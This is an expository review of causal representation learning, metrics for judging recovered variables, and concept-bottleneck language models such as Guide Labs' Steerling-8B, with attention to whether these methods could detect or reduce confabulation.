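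A larger obstacle is the number of variables. An image may depend on a thousand latent causes, and most theorems then require about a thousand environments. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) tried to recover only the concepts of interest. They treat a simple concept as a direction a in the space of representations. The amount of the concept in an image with representation z is v = ⟨a, z⟩, the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of a and z. For example, the representations of all images with the same intensity of red lie on one flat slice of that space.

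Their environments come from sorting data, with no need for experiments. Suppose that people go through a large collection of photographs and keep those that appear to have redness b. Their judgement is slightly noisy, with a normally distributed error of variance σ². Compared with the full collection, the sorted one contains photographs of redness v more or less often by a factor whose logarithm is

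−v²/(2σ²) + bv/σ² + constant

This depends on redness and nothing else, even if red objects in the collection also tend to be round or edible. Rajendran and colleagues therefore give a network a final layer with the form of this expression and train it to tell the sorted photographs from the full collection. They prove that n + 2 collections, including the full one, are typically enough to recover n concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift. For five concepts, that means seven collections, even if the images had a thousand latent causes. To make the concepts separable, there must also be a collection for each pair that is sorted by one concept and not the other.

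The guarantee assumes that people sort only by the intended concept. If grass influenced their judgement of which photographs showed cows, the recovered concept would include grass. Sorting is also a form of observation, so the method recovers a category without showing what would happen if somebody changed it. This makes the task much easier than recovering causes, but predicting the effects of such interventions was part of the aim of causal representation learning.

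In tests on artificial data, the recovered concepts matched the true ones closely, with an R² of at least 0.94. However, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every metric it examined for this kind of recovery fails in at least one common setting, so such scores may be misleading.

Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make a language model more truthful. They assumed that LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion weights, represented truth as a direction. An existing technique estimates that direction by subtracting the representation of a false answer from that of a true answer to the same question, then averaging the differences across pairs. If the pairs are varied enough, differences in topic and wording should cancel out, leaving the difference in truth. The technique then adds a multiple of this average to the model's representation while it answers. Rajendran and colleagues gave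 more weight in the average to examples similar to the current question.

On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the new version raised accuracy from 25.7% to 29.5%. The existing technique reached 28.8%, and adding a random direction gave 25.8%. The new version also raised the model's error in predicting text from 2.16 to 2.61, while the existing technique raised it to 2.41. This is weak evidence on confabulation, because the model judged answers rather than generating them, and the gain over the existing technique was less than one percentage point. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers assumed that ordinary training had already found the concept.

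### The activations of language models

The raw data can also come from inside a language model. The measurements x are then its activations, the numbers that its layers compute, and the aim is to find the concepts that explain them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers who study these activations face the same ambiguity as the greenhouse learner and often overlook it.

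Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. Different lists can score almost equally well, so a feature that seems to stand for one concept might be split or blended in another list. Asking a second model to describe each feature doesn't establish that it stands for one concept, because such descriptions can score highly even on random structure.

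Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three levels to the evidence. Take a model that refuses some harmful requests:

- A probe that predicts refusals from the activations shows a correlation.
- Changing the activations and observing more refusals shows that the change has an effect under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the model normally refuses by that route, since other routes might have the same effect.
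- Claiming that a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal with different activations requires a counterfactual, and so a model of what would have stayed the same.

Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers by comparing the wording of each claim with the evidence for it. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are wrong. The classification also depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal.

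Some researchers object that none of this matters if an interpretation helps with a well-chosen practical task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports wider use only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that stop working on new kinds of text and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when the question is rephrased. They also accept that many tasks don't need full identifiability. Steering a model may require only identifying the right group of variables, whereas editing a single fact requires separating it from related facts.

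One proposed remedy is the sparse shift autoencoder, which trains on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It is trained to represent each difference using few variables, and under its assumptions it recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together in the pairs.

The same limit would apply to a search for truth inside a language model. If the true statements in the pairs are also the more familiar ones, the method may recover a blend of truth and familiarity, which would be least reliable on popular misconceptions. To separate the two, researchers would need pairs that include familiar falsehoods and obscure truths.

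## Testing the recovery of causes where the answer is known

A theorem can guarantee that a method recovers hidden causes if certain assumptions hold, but researchers still need to check that the method works on real measurements from a system with known causes. Most have tested their methods on simulated data generated to fit their own assumptions. Others have used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs, although its causal structure is largely guesswork. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, criticise one popular causal diagram for these photographs because it makes gender a cause of open eyes. Another diagram treats age and gender as independent. When earlier researchers found that the two were linked in the photographs, they removed photographs until the data fit the diagram.

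### A tunnel with five controls

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Motors can rotate two polarising filters between the lamp and the camera. An experimenter sets five controls: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂. Sensors measure the light at several points, the lamp's electric current and the filters' angles. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which introduced the apparatus, lists 41 variables besides the images, 32 of which an experimenter can change.

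The filters let through a share of the light proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β, where the small constant β accounts for the light that passes even when the filters are perpendicular. The brightness of the image depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames show each angle separately. A small network trained on 5,000 images labeled with the control settings predicted the settings for new images with an R² of 0.98, so the images contain the information needed to recover them. Gamella and colleagues chose how the controls would influence one another, so their test covers only the step from causes to measurements.

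They tried three methods:

- Contrastive CRL (causal representation learning) compares undisturbed images with images from five experiments, each of which shifts one control. It had 60,000 images in total.
- Multiview CRL looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common, such as an image and a sensor reading.
- CITRIS learns from a long sequence of images and a record of which control, if any, the experimenter changed at each step.

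They also ran each method on a simulated tunnel, which computes noise-free images and readings from the same controls. The table gives the results for two of the methods. The mean correlation is the average strength of the correlation between each control and the one recovered variable paired with it. Errors in the causal graph are missing or extra arrows, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors.

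| Method and score | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: mean correlation | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching control | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a control that doesn't match | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Multiview CRL had one partial success. The lamp's colours affect both the images and the light sensors, and the method recovered them fairly well, with R² values of 0.81, 0.71 and 0.88 under one typical choice of settings. It should have found the angles more easily, because each angle sensor measures the angle almost exactly. But the part of the network that processes images failed to find the angles, and the R² averaged over images and sensor was only about 0.38. That part was capable of the task, since it reached 0.99 when Gamella and colleagues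 trained it with the right answers.

### Why the methods failed

Contrastive CRL did well in the simulated tunnel and badly in the real one. Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to noise, which in the real tunnel comes from the sensors and from the lamp flickering 2,000 times a second. That is plausible, since the method has to detect small changes between experiments. However, the simulator also smooths out fine details such as reflections, so noise may not be the only reason. Adding noise to the simulated images would help show how much of the difference it explains.

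The other two methods did about equally badly in both tunnels, so noise can't be their main problem. They may have had too little data, or training may have settled on a poor solution. Changing the settings doesn't seem to fix Contrastive CRL, whose score on real images stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations. CITRIS may have done worse partly because Gamella and colleagues left out a step that its developers had used to choose among trained versions. They left it out because it requires the true values of the controls, which a scientist with a real problem wouldn't have.

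A corrected version of the paper, written after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the developers of Multiview CRL, makes clear that different settings of the controls always produce different images, as many theorems require. It also fixes a false statement about R². It still reports that all three methods failed.

*CDFM* (2026) describes a later model that learned from simulated causal systems and then did well at inferring the causal graph of the same tunnel. Its problem was easier because it was given the tunnel's measured variables and did not have to find them in images. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* starts from images and reports recovering the exact graph among four hidden variables that describe a seesaw and some balls. However, its 10,000 images were simulated and reduced to 256 black or white pixels each.

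Some theorists have responded by trying to recover less detail. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), some of whom developed the score-based method from the greenhouse example, argue that the assumptions behind existing guarantees rarely all hold at once. They prove that a learner can recover the group of variables that a set of interventions affects, without separating its members, if the group includes all of its members' direct causes and the interventions are varied enough. In simulated images of a robot, their method kept much of the information about such a group even though the data broke several assumptions.

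### More complicated scenes

The light tunnel has only five causes. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated 24 kinds of scene with between 3 and more than 100 causal variables each. Their roughly 200,000 images and 140,000 videos show people in rooms, colliding objects, robots at work and city traffic. Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they know every variable and causal link.

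They tested four methods on three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light bending as it passes between materials. The average scores were:

| Method | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the right answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

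Three of the methods score well on R² but poorly on the mean correlation. The greenhouse example shows how this can happen. Its two invented variables, u₁ and u₂, were equal mixtures of temperature and humidity. Anyone with both numbers can calculate the temperature exactly, so R² is 1. But each invented variable has a correlation of only 0.71 with either real one, so the mean correlation is also 0.71. A high R² shows that a representation has kept the information, as the original pixels also do, while the mean correlation is meant to show whether the method has separated the causes. Contrastive Learning and Multiview are designed to recover only groups of variables, so their low mean correlations are less surprising.

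The scenes also break the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change needs at least 2n + 1 environments when n variables differ between them, but it had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the method's mean correlation clearly improved, as the theory predicts. In a test on images of people in rooms, they gave the method the wrong environment labels, and its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

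Causes were harder to recover from video. The five video methods had mean correlations between 0.17 and 0.25 on two scenes, one of falling objects and one of a robot. R² values were lower for the falling objects, and Chen and colleagues suspect that small objects made that scene difficult.

### How a bad method can get a good score

The mean correlation is the field's most common measure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* found it in 25 of 62 papers on recovering hidden variables, and R² in 9. The mean correlation works well when the true variables are independent, but causes and their effects are usually dependent.

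Suppose that temperature z₁ and humidity z₂ each have a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. A poor method returns their sum, z₁ + z₂, as both of its recovered variables. It can't tell a warm, dry greenhouse from a cool, humid one. The covariance of the sum with temperature is 1 + ρ, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ, so their correlation is

(1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

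The sum has the same correlation with humidity, so this is also the mean correlation. It rises from 0.71 when temperature and humidity are independent to 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, even though the method hasn't improved. R² has the same problem, because it is the square of this correlation, which is 0.95 when ρ is 0.9. If somebody uses a humidifier to set the humidity at random, the two causes are no longer correlated, and the sum explains only half of the variation in temperature. The score is therefore misleading about interventions like this one, which are what people want to use a causal model for.

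*Who Guards the Guardians?* reports false positives as high as 0.97 in its simulations, where every recovered variable was a mixture of the true ones. The mean correlation can also be perfect when a method finds only one of ten variables, because the paper's version averages only over the variables that have a match. DCI-D, a measure of how far each recovered variable specialises in one cause, has the same flaw. It also falls almost to zero when the causes are only moderately mixed, even if no information is lost.

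Noise can score well when there are few samples, because some of its numbers will match the true variables by luck. In one test, a representation made of noise had a mean correlation of 0.83. The paper warns that this could affect studies of language models, whose representations contain thousands of numbers. That risk seems smaller than the paper suggests, because its formula puts the score of noise at roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m numbers and n samples, which is about 0.2 for 4,096 numbers and 400 samples. Researchers can check by scoring a random representation of the same size, as the paper recommends.

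### Treating a representation as an instrument

A thermometer is useful because its reading depends on temperature and not on humidity. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, propose judging learned representations in the same way. For each recovered variable ẑ_j and each true cause z_i, they test whether

ẑ_j is independent of z_i, given all the other true causes

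For a supposed thermometer, this means comparing moments when the temperature was the same. If the reading still changes with humidity, the instrument isn't measuring temperature alone. Their score, T-MEX, counts the tests whose results differ from the expected pattern, so 0 is best. The method that returned the sum twice should get a score of 2, because its "temperature" depends on humidity and its "humidity" depends on temperature. The test can detect this even when the causes are correlated, although it needs more data if the correlation is strong.

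In a simulation, Yao and colleagues wanted a representation that measured one hidden variable and was unaffected by two others. They needed this variable to estimate a treatment's effect, because it influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A well-trained representation had an average T-MEX of 0.12. When they mixed in the other two variables, T-MEX rose to 2.00, but R² for the intended variable was still 0.94. Representations with higher T-MEX led to larger errors in the estimated effect.

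Whether a measuring instrument is good enough depends on its use. A scientist studying plant growth can adjust for temperature using a thermometer with an unknown scale, as long as it gives a different reading for every temperature. But the scientist needs to know the scale to state how much growth changes per degree.

T-MEX requires the true values of the causes for at least a sample of the data, and its statistical tests weaken as the number of causes grows, so they may miss contamination. *Who Guards the Guardians?* finds that T-MEX fully meets none of the paper's four requirements for a good measure. It recommends R² when causes are correlated, but Yao and colleagues reject R² in that situation. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since R² is a reasonable check that information has survived but can't show that a variable measures only one cause.

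### Measuring how ants respond to a pathogen

Yao and colleagues also applied their score to a biological experiment. Biologists had randomly chosen which groups of three ants to expose to a pathogen and which to keep as controls, then filmed them to find out whether exposure changed how much they groomed. Watching every frame is slow, so a network learns from a small number of labelled frames and labels the rest.

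A network can label most frames correctly and still misestimate the pathogen's effect on grooming. Suppose that unexposed ants groom in 20% of frames and exposed ants in 30%, so the true effect is 10 percentage points. A network labels every frame of the unexposed ants correctly, but wrongly reports grooming in an additional 10% of the exposed ants' frames. If the groups have equal numbers of frames, the network is 95% accurate, but the estimated effect is 20 points, twice the true one. T-MEX can detect this error because the network's labels depend on exposure even among frames with the same true behaviour.

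Yao and colleagues computed T-MEX for 2,400 networks and compared those that were right on more than 80% of frames. Networks with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller errors in the estimated effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). The networks with a T-MEX of 0 were also more accurate on average, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment supports T-MEX as a check on scientific measurements. It doesn't show that a method can discover causes without labels, because people had labelled grooming for the networks.

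### Measuring truth in a language model

None of these experiments involves text or counts false statements, so they provide no direct evidence about confabulation. They are relevant to the search for truth inside a language model because a method may recover a blend of truth and familiarity. If truth and familiarity have a correlation of 0.9 in a set of test statements, a detector that adds them with equal weight has a correlation of 0.97 with truth, as in the greenhouse example, and would look reliable.

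The test that Yao and colleagues propose would expose a detector that responds to familiarity rather than truth, because its readings would differ between familiar and unfamiliar statements even when all of them were true. A detector that passed would be better, but researchers would still need to measure whether using it made the model state fewer falsehoods.

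## Making a model predict through named concepts: from bird photographs to Steerling-8B

Unlike causal representation learning, which recovers variables without names, a concept bottleneck starts with named concepts. The developer lists the concepts an answer should depend on, trains the network to score each one, and makes it predict the answer from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

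### Two mappings and two losses

The first part of the network, g, turns an input x into scores for k concepts. The second part, f, turns the scores into a prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The X-ray model predicts the severity of a patient's arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs, and the bird model predicts the species from concepts such as wing colour. A developer can adapt an ordinary network with little rebuilding, by resizing one of its layers to hold one number per concept.

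Each training example needs two kinds of label, the right answer y and the true concepts c. The task loss measures errors in the answer, and the concept loss measures errors in the scores. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to score the concepts while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The developer joins them only afterwards.
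- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including the mistakes in them.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once from a combined loss.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, write the combined loss for one example as

CE(f(g(x)), y) + (λ/k) × Σ_j CE(ĉ_j, c_j)

where ĉ_j is the score for concept j. CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic measure of error, and λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the task.

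All three versions had a task error comparable to that of ordinary networks, even though reducing an X-ray to a short list of findings could have discarded a lot of useful detail.

The bottleneck also lets a person correct the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f calculates severity as 0.5 + 1.5 × (bone spurs) + 1.2 × (narrowed joint). The network scores a knee at 0.2 for spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, which gives a severity of about 1.9. A radiologist who can see spurs in the image changes the first score to 1, and the severity rises to about 3.1 without retraining. When Koh and colleagues replaced wrong concept scores with right ones, the predictions became significantly more accurate.

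The correction is an intervention on the network, and it shows what the network would predict for a knee with spurs. It doesn't show what would happen to a patient if a surgeon removed the spurs, because f has learned only how spurs and severity are correlated in the records. A bottleneck gives the network concepts, but the network can still link them to the answer by statistical pattern matching.

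The part that detects the concepts can have the same fault. A network could score "cow" from the grass, and somebody who saw only the scores would not notice. Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models gave some protection against this. In a version of the bird test where each species had a typical background in training but not in testing, these models made fewer errors than an ordinary network, probably because many species share each attribute, so the background is a worse clue to wing colour than to species.

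### When a score carries more than its name

Suppose a network must tell cows, goats and camels apart using a single concept, "has horns", and every cow and goat in the pictures has them. A plain yes or no would separate the camels, but f would have to guess between cow and goat. But the score is a number between 0 and 1, so if g gives cows 0.90, goats 0.99 and camels 0.01, f can identify every animal. The concept scores would still count as fully accurate, since anything above 0.5 is a yes. The score for "has horns" has become a code for the species, which researchers call leakage.

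Joint training favors the code. If cows and goats are equally common, guessing between them adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss for each horned animal. Using 0.90 and 0.99 instead of 1 adds an average of only 0.06 to the concept loss. The code therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 12. Even then, g could output 0.99 and 0.999 instead, which would lower the total loss until λ reached about 125.

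Leakage also undermines users' corrections. A user who sees a horn score of 0.90 for a cow, and is certain it has horns, might raise the score to 1, which would make the network classify the cow as a goat.

Independent training prevents this particular code because f is trained only on zeros and ones, so it cannot learn different meanings for 0.90 and 0.99. The drawback is that f is not trained on g's mistakes. Another option is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to f.

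*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a third remedy, the Minimal CBM. Like an ordinary bottleneck, it predicts each concept from its part of the representation, but it also predicts that part from the concept. Given only "has horns: yes", this reverse prediction must be the same number for a cow and a goat, so penalizing its errors pushes the two animals' scores together.

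With any of these remedies, the network can no longer tell a cow from a goat, because its only concept is horns. The developer then has to add a concept, such as "has a beard", or provide a separate channel for information that the named concepts don't cover.

More concepts require more labels, and experts are expensive, so many developers get concept labels from models that process both images and text. But these models also hallucinate. Debole and colleagues note that bottlenecks trained this way can match the usual task accuracy with considerably less accurate concepts, which makes their explanations worse. In their method, experts label a small share of the images, and the method extends those labels to images with similar representations in a model. With expert labels on as little as 1% of the data, its concepts were more accurate than those from machine labels alone, and their scores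 were better calibrated.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Sun and colleagues brought the design to language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), or CB-LLM. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they used ChatGPT to define concepts for two collections of reviews and one of news stories, whose concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. An article can be correctly labelled as sport even if it gives the wrong result of a match, so accuracy on these labels is no evidence about confabulation.

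Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, considered such lists too narrow for a general language model. It released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and the technical report in June. The model has about 8 billion weights and learned by filling in hidden tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token.

The concepts came from the training text. Guide Labs split a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly a few sentences long. Mistral Small, an open language model, tagged each chunk with short phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program then grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral Small name the others, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are topics, such as "Blockchain-based digital assets", and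 the remaining 126 or so cover tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment.

A much smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled the full collection, about 11 billion chunks with 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels are rough. Mistral Small rated them on chunks held out from training, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Guide Labs counted a rating of 2, "weakly present", as a success.

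A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, without giving the position. During training, Steerling-8B estimates a probability k_t that the concept is present at each token t, and combines them into the probability that it occurs at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

If the probabilities at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.93. The concept loss compares this result with the label. It treats an unlabelled concept as absent, although the labelling model may have missed it.

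### An output that is an exact sum

An ordinary language model ends with a list of numbers, h, which its output layer turns into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' learned directions, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model forms during training. One loss trains û to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out of h, and another penalises linear correlation between û and k̂. The residual, ε, is what remains of h.

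The output layer is linear, so the score of a token y is also a sum of three parts:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A named concept with activation k_i and direction K_i contributes k_i × (K_i·W_y) to the score for y, where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for y and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts are active at any token.

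Take the sentence "After the tenants moved out, the landlord returned their …", with "deposit" and "dog" as the only candidates. All the numbers here are invented:

| Part | Activation | Contribution to "deposit" | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Pets | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
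| Residual | | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The probabilities depend on the difference between the totals. A lead of 3.0 gives "deposit" a probability of 95%.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), from Guide Labs, uses a tenant's question about an unreturned deposit to demonstrate how to suppress a concept, in this case "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". In the invented example, setting the activation of tenancy law to zero lowers the score for "deposit" to 0.8. It also raises the score for "dog" to 2.3, because the concept had been lowering it, and gives "dog" a probability of 82%.

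That rise is a side effect, and it can fill a text with words unrelated to the topic. Guide Labs later changed the method to subtract a concept's contribution only from the tokens the concept favours. "Deposit" still falls to 0.8, but "dog" stays at 1.4 and gets a probability of 65%. The full method also pushes the model away from the concept in earlier layers, and the sum can't predict the effect of that.

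The residual must keep its old value during such an edit. It is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for, so recalculating it would restore the removed part.

### How much bypasses the named concepts

The sum is exact because the residual is whatever remains of h after the other two terms are subtracted, so it would be exact for any two lists of numbers. As long as Steerling-8B keeps its residual, the output layer receives the same h as it would without any concepts, so the module isn't a bottleneck in the original sense. Guide Labs recognises that if the residual carried most of the prediction, the decomposition would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". It randomly dropped the residual during part of the training to discourage this.

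*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual, in which every prediction had to pass through named or unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and kept the residual. With the residual, the model chose the right ending for 36% of the short passages in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with about 31% without it.

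In the finished Steerling-8B, the concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction and the residual for 12.4%. Guide Labs calculates these shares from the absolute values of the three parts of a token's score. *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the result for the smaller model, because a network trained with a residual can learn things it would not have learned otherwise, and may later store most of them outside the residual.

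But the 87.6% combines named and unlabelled concepts, and Guide Labs gives no separate figure for the named ones. The share that bypasses the named concepts is therefore at least 12.4% and could be far higher. In the invented example, the named concepts' contributions to "dog" almost cancel out, adding only 0.1 to the total score of 1.4, while the unlabelled concept adds 1.0. By Guide Labs' measure, 79% of the score comes from concepts, though only 7% comes from named ones.

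### The cost in accuracy

Steerling-8B used about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The main training run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks. Guide Labs compares the result with open models of similar size that used at least twice as much computation. The last column below, worked out from the published scores, leaves out the two mathematics tests:

| Model | Computation | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
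|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable budgets. It is ahead of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but ten points behind LLaDA, which also learned by filling in hidden tokens. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from mathematics, which Guide Labs emphasised in a final stage of training because the model was weak at it. On the other five tests, Steerling-8B has the lowest average of the seven models. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

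Comparisons like this mix the effect of the concepts with differences in data and training. For a cleaner test, Guide Labs trained the same networks with and without the concept module at a range of smaller sizes, for both next-token prediction and filling in hidden tokens. The versions with concepts predicted text slightly worse, but their losses fell slightly faster as computation increased, so the gap did not widen. Guide Labs attributes this to the fixed list of concepts, which is a greater burden on the smallest networks. The module made up about 89% of the weights in a network with a 10-million-weight core but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

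These matched runs used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, some 250 times fewer than Steerling-8B. Guide Labs reports no ordinary model of Steerling-8B's size for comparison, so the effect of concepts on performance at that size is an extrapolation. The company used the small runs to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the right token a probability about 10% lower than expected. That is a decent forecast for such a large increase in scale, but it tests only the trend for concept models and doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done.

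Guide Labs also found that interpretability improved with scale. Larger runs detected concepts more accurately, separated named from unlabelled concepts better and sent more of each prediction through the two kinds combined. The fitted trends explain 50% to 73% of the variation. But in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the parts for named and unlabelled concepts began to overlap much more, and Guide Labs had to change the training method to reverse some of this.

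### Whether the label describes the feature

A feature trained to respond when a label is present may also carry information that the label doesn't describe. Guide Labs gives the example of a feature called "sports" that also carries information about gender, which is another case of leakage. The sum would correctly show how much that feature added to the word "he", but even an exact sum can't reveal the leakage, so a reader would wrongly conclude that sport was the reason.

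Guide Labs' main defence resembles independent training. At the start, the output layer receives the labelled concepts in place of the model's own estimates, so those estimates can't carry extra information to the output. The share of labelled concepts then falls to half. In a small test, the features matched their names less well when the share fell to zero during the main run, scoring about 2.6 instead of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. The share still reaches zero in the final stage, because the model has to work without labels when people use it.

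A human study tested the names. Nine people looked at words that were unusually common in the chunks for each of 100 concepts, and found a recognisable idea in 55% of their ratings and noise in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
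| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

So the names are good, at least for concepts with clear word lists. But the study examined the training text, and its result does not depend on how Steerling-8B behaves.

Another measure looks inside the model. For each concept, Guide Labs lists the tokens that the concept's direction favours most and asks Mistral Small how well they fit the concept's name. The average score is 3.77, between "partially" and "mostly". This is a fair test of whether a feature called "academic publishers" promotes words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin". But Mistral Small also tagged the text and named the concepts, so it may overlook its own mistakes. And a feature that promotes all the right words could still respond to other things besides the named concept.

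Guide Labs also tested whether adding a concept's direction to the model while it was writing would move the text towards that topic. After the main training run, it did, but the quality suffered, and roughly a third of the concepts didn't activate at any strength. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance, with a combined score for topic and quality of 1.16 out of 2, compared with 1.02 for adding directions. The company then trained the model to respond to added concepts and to use the associated words, which raised the score for adding directions to 1.15. An earlier test by Nguyen, on 100 concepts, also found a large shift towards the topic and some loss of quality. These experiments show that the directions affect the output, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses them in the same way when nobody adds them, especially after training that rewarded the effect.

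A stricter test would hold the labelled concept fixed and vary something else, as Yao and colleagues did with their measure T-MEX. If the "sports" feature changed between articles about men's and women's football that were otherwise alike, its name would not fully describe it. Guide Labs doesn't report such a test, although the labels for one already exist, since the 33,732 entries include references to demographic groups. The closest experiment it reports is by Ismail and colleagues, who found that a probe could detect named concepts more easily in the concept part of the representation than in the remainder. A probe could still find some of them in the remainder, in which case suppressing a concept would not remove it completely.

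### The right topic and the wrong fact

The technical report doesn't measure confabulation. Its closest test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Steerling-8B answered 46.4% of them correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. But choosing one of four answers doesn't show how often a model states falsehoods when it writes freely, or whether it abstains when it should. The matched pairs of small models, with and without concepts, would be suitable for measuring this because they share their data and design. Guide Labs compared such pairs on text prediction and, as Ismail and colleagues report, on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, but it doesn't report how many false statements they made.

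One of Guide Labs' own demonstrations shows why the concepts may not help much. Asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, a version of Steerling-8B tuned to follow instructions advises against it and warns that "you face systemic risk". This is wrong because systemic risk affects the whole market, while the danger of owning a single stock is that something goes wrong at that one company. The concepts that Guide Labs lists for a passage of this answer include "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Risk and Danger", which are appropriate but would be equally appropriate if the statement were true.

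Most of the named concepts are topics, and a topic rarely determines whether a statement is true. Active concepts for birthdays and computer scientists wouldn't help a model find Kalai's birthday. Named concepts might reveal a confabulation caused by mixing up subjects, such as when a football concept is active in an answer about a chemist. Guide Labs hasn't tested this either.

Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs claims only that the passages are similar to the output, not that they caused it. For the advice about savings, one of the three closest passages is about somebody with "$500,000 locked up in stocks" who could borrow to invest more. The passage is on the same subject, but a reader couldn't use it to check the claim about risk.

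### Designing concepts instead of finding them

Shani (2026) argues in *From Found to Designed* that developers should build concepts into language models deliberately, as they already choose how to split text into tokens. The usual alternative is to search for concepts in a finished model, but Shani objects that the results are unstable. When researchers retrain the same model from a different random start, only a fraction of the features found by sparse autoencoders reappear. Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem because its list of concept names is fixed before training.

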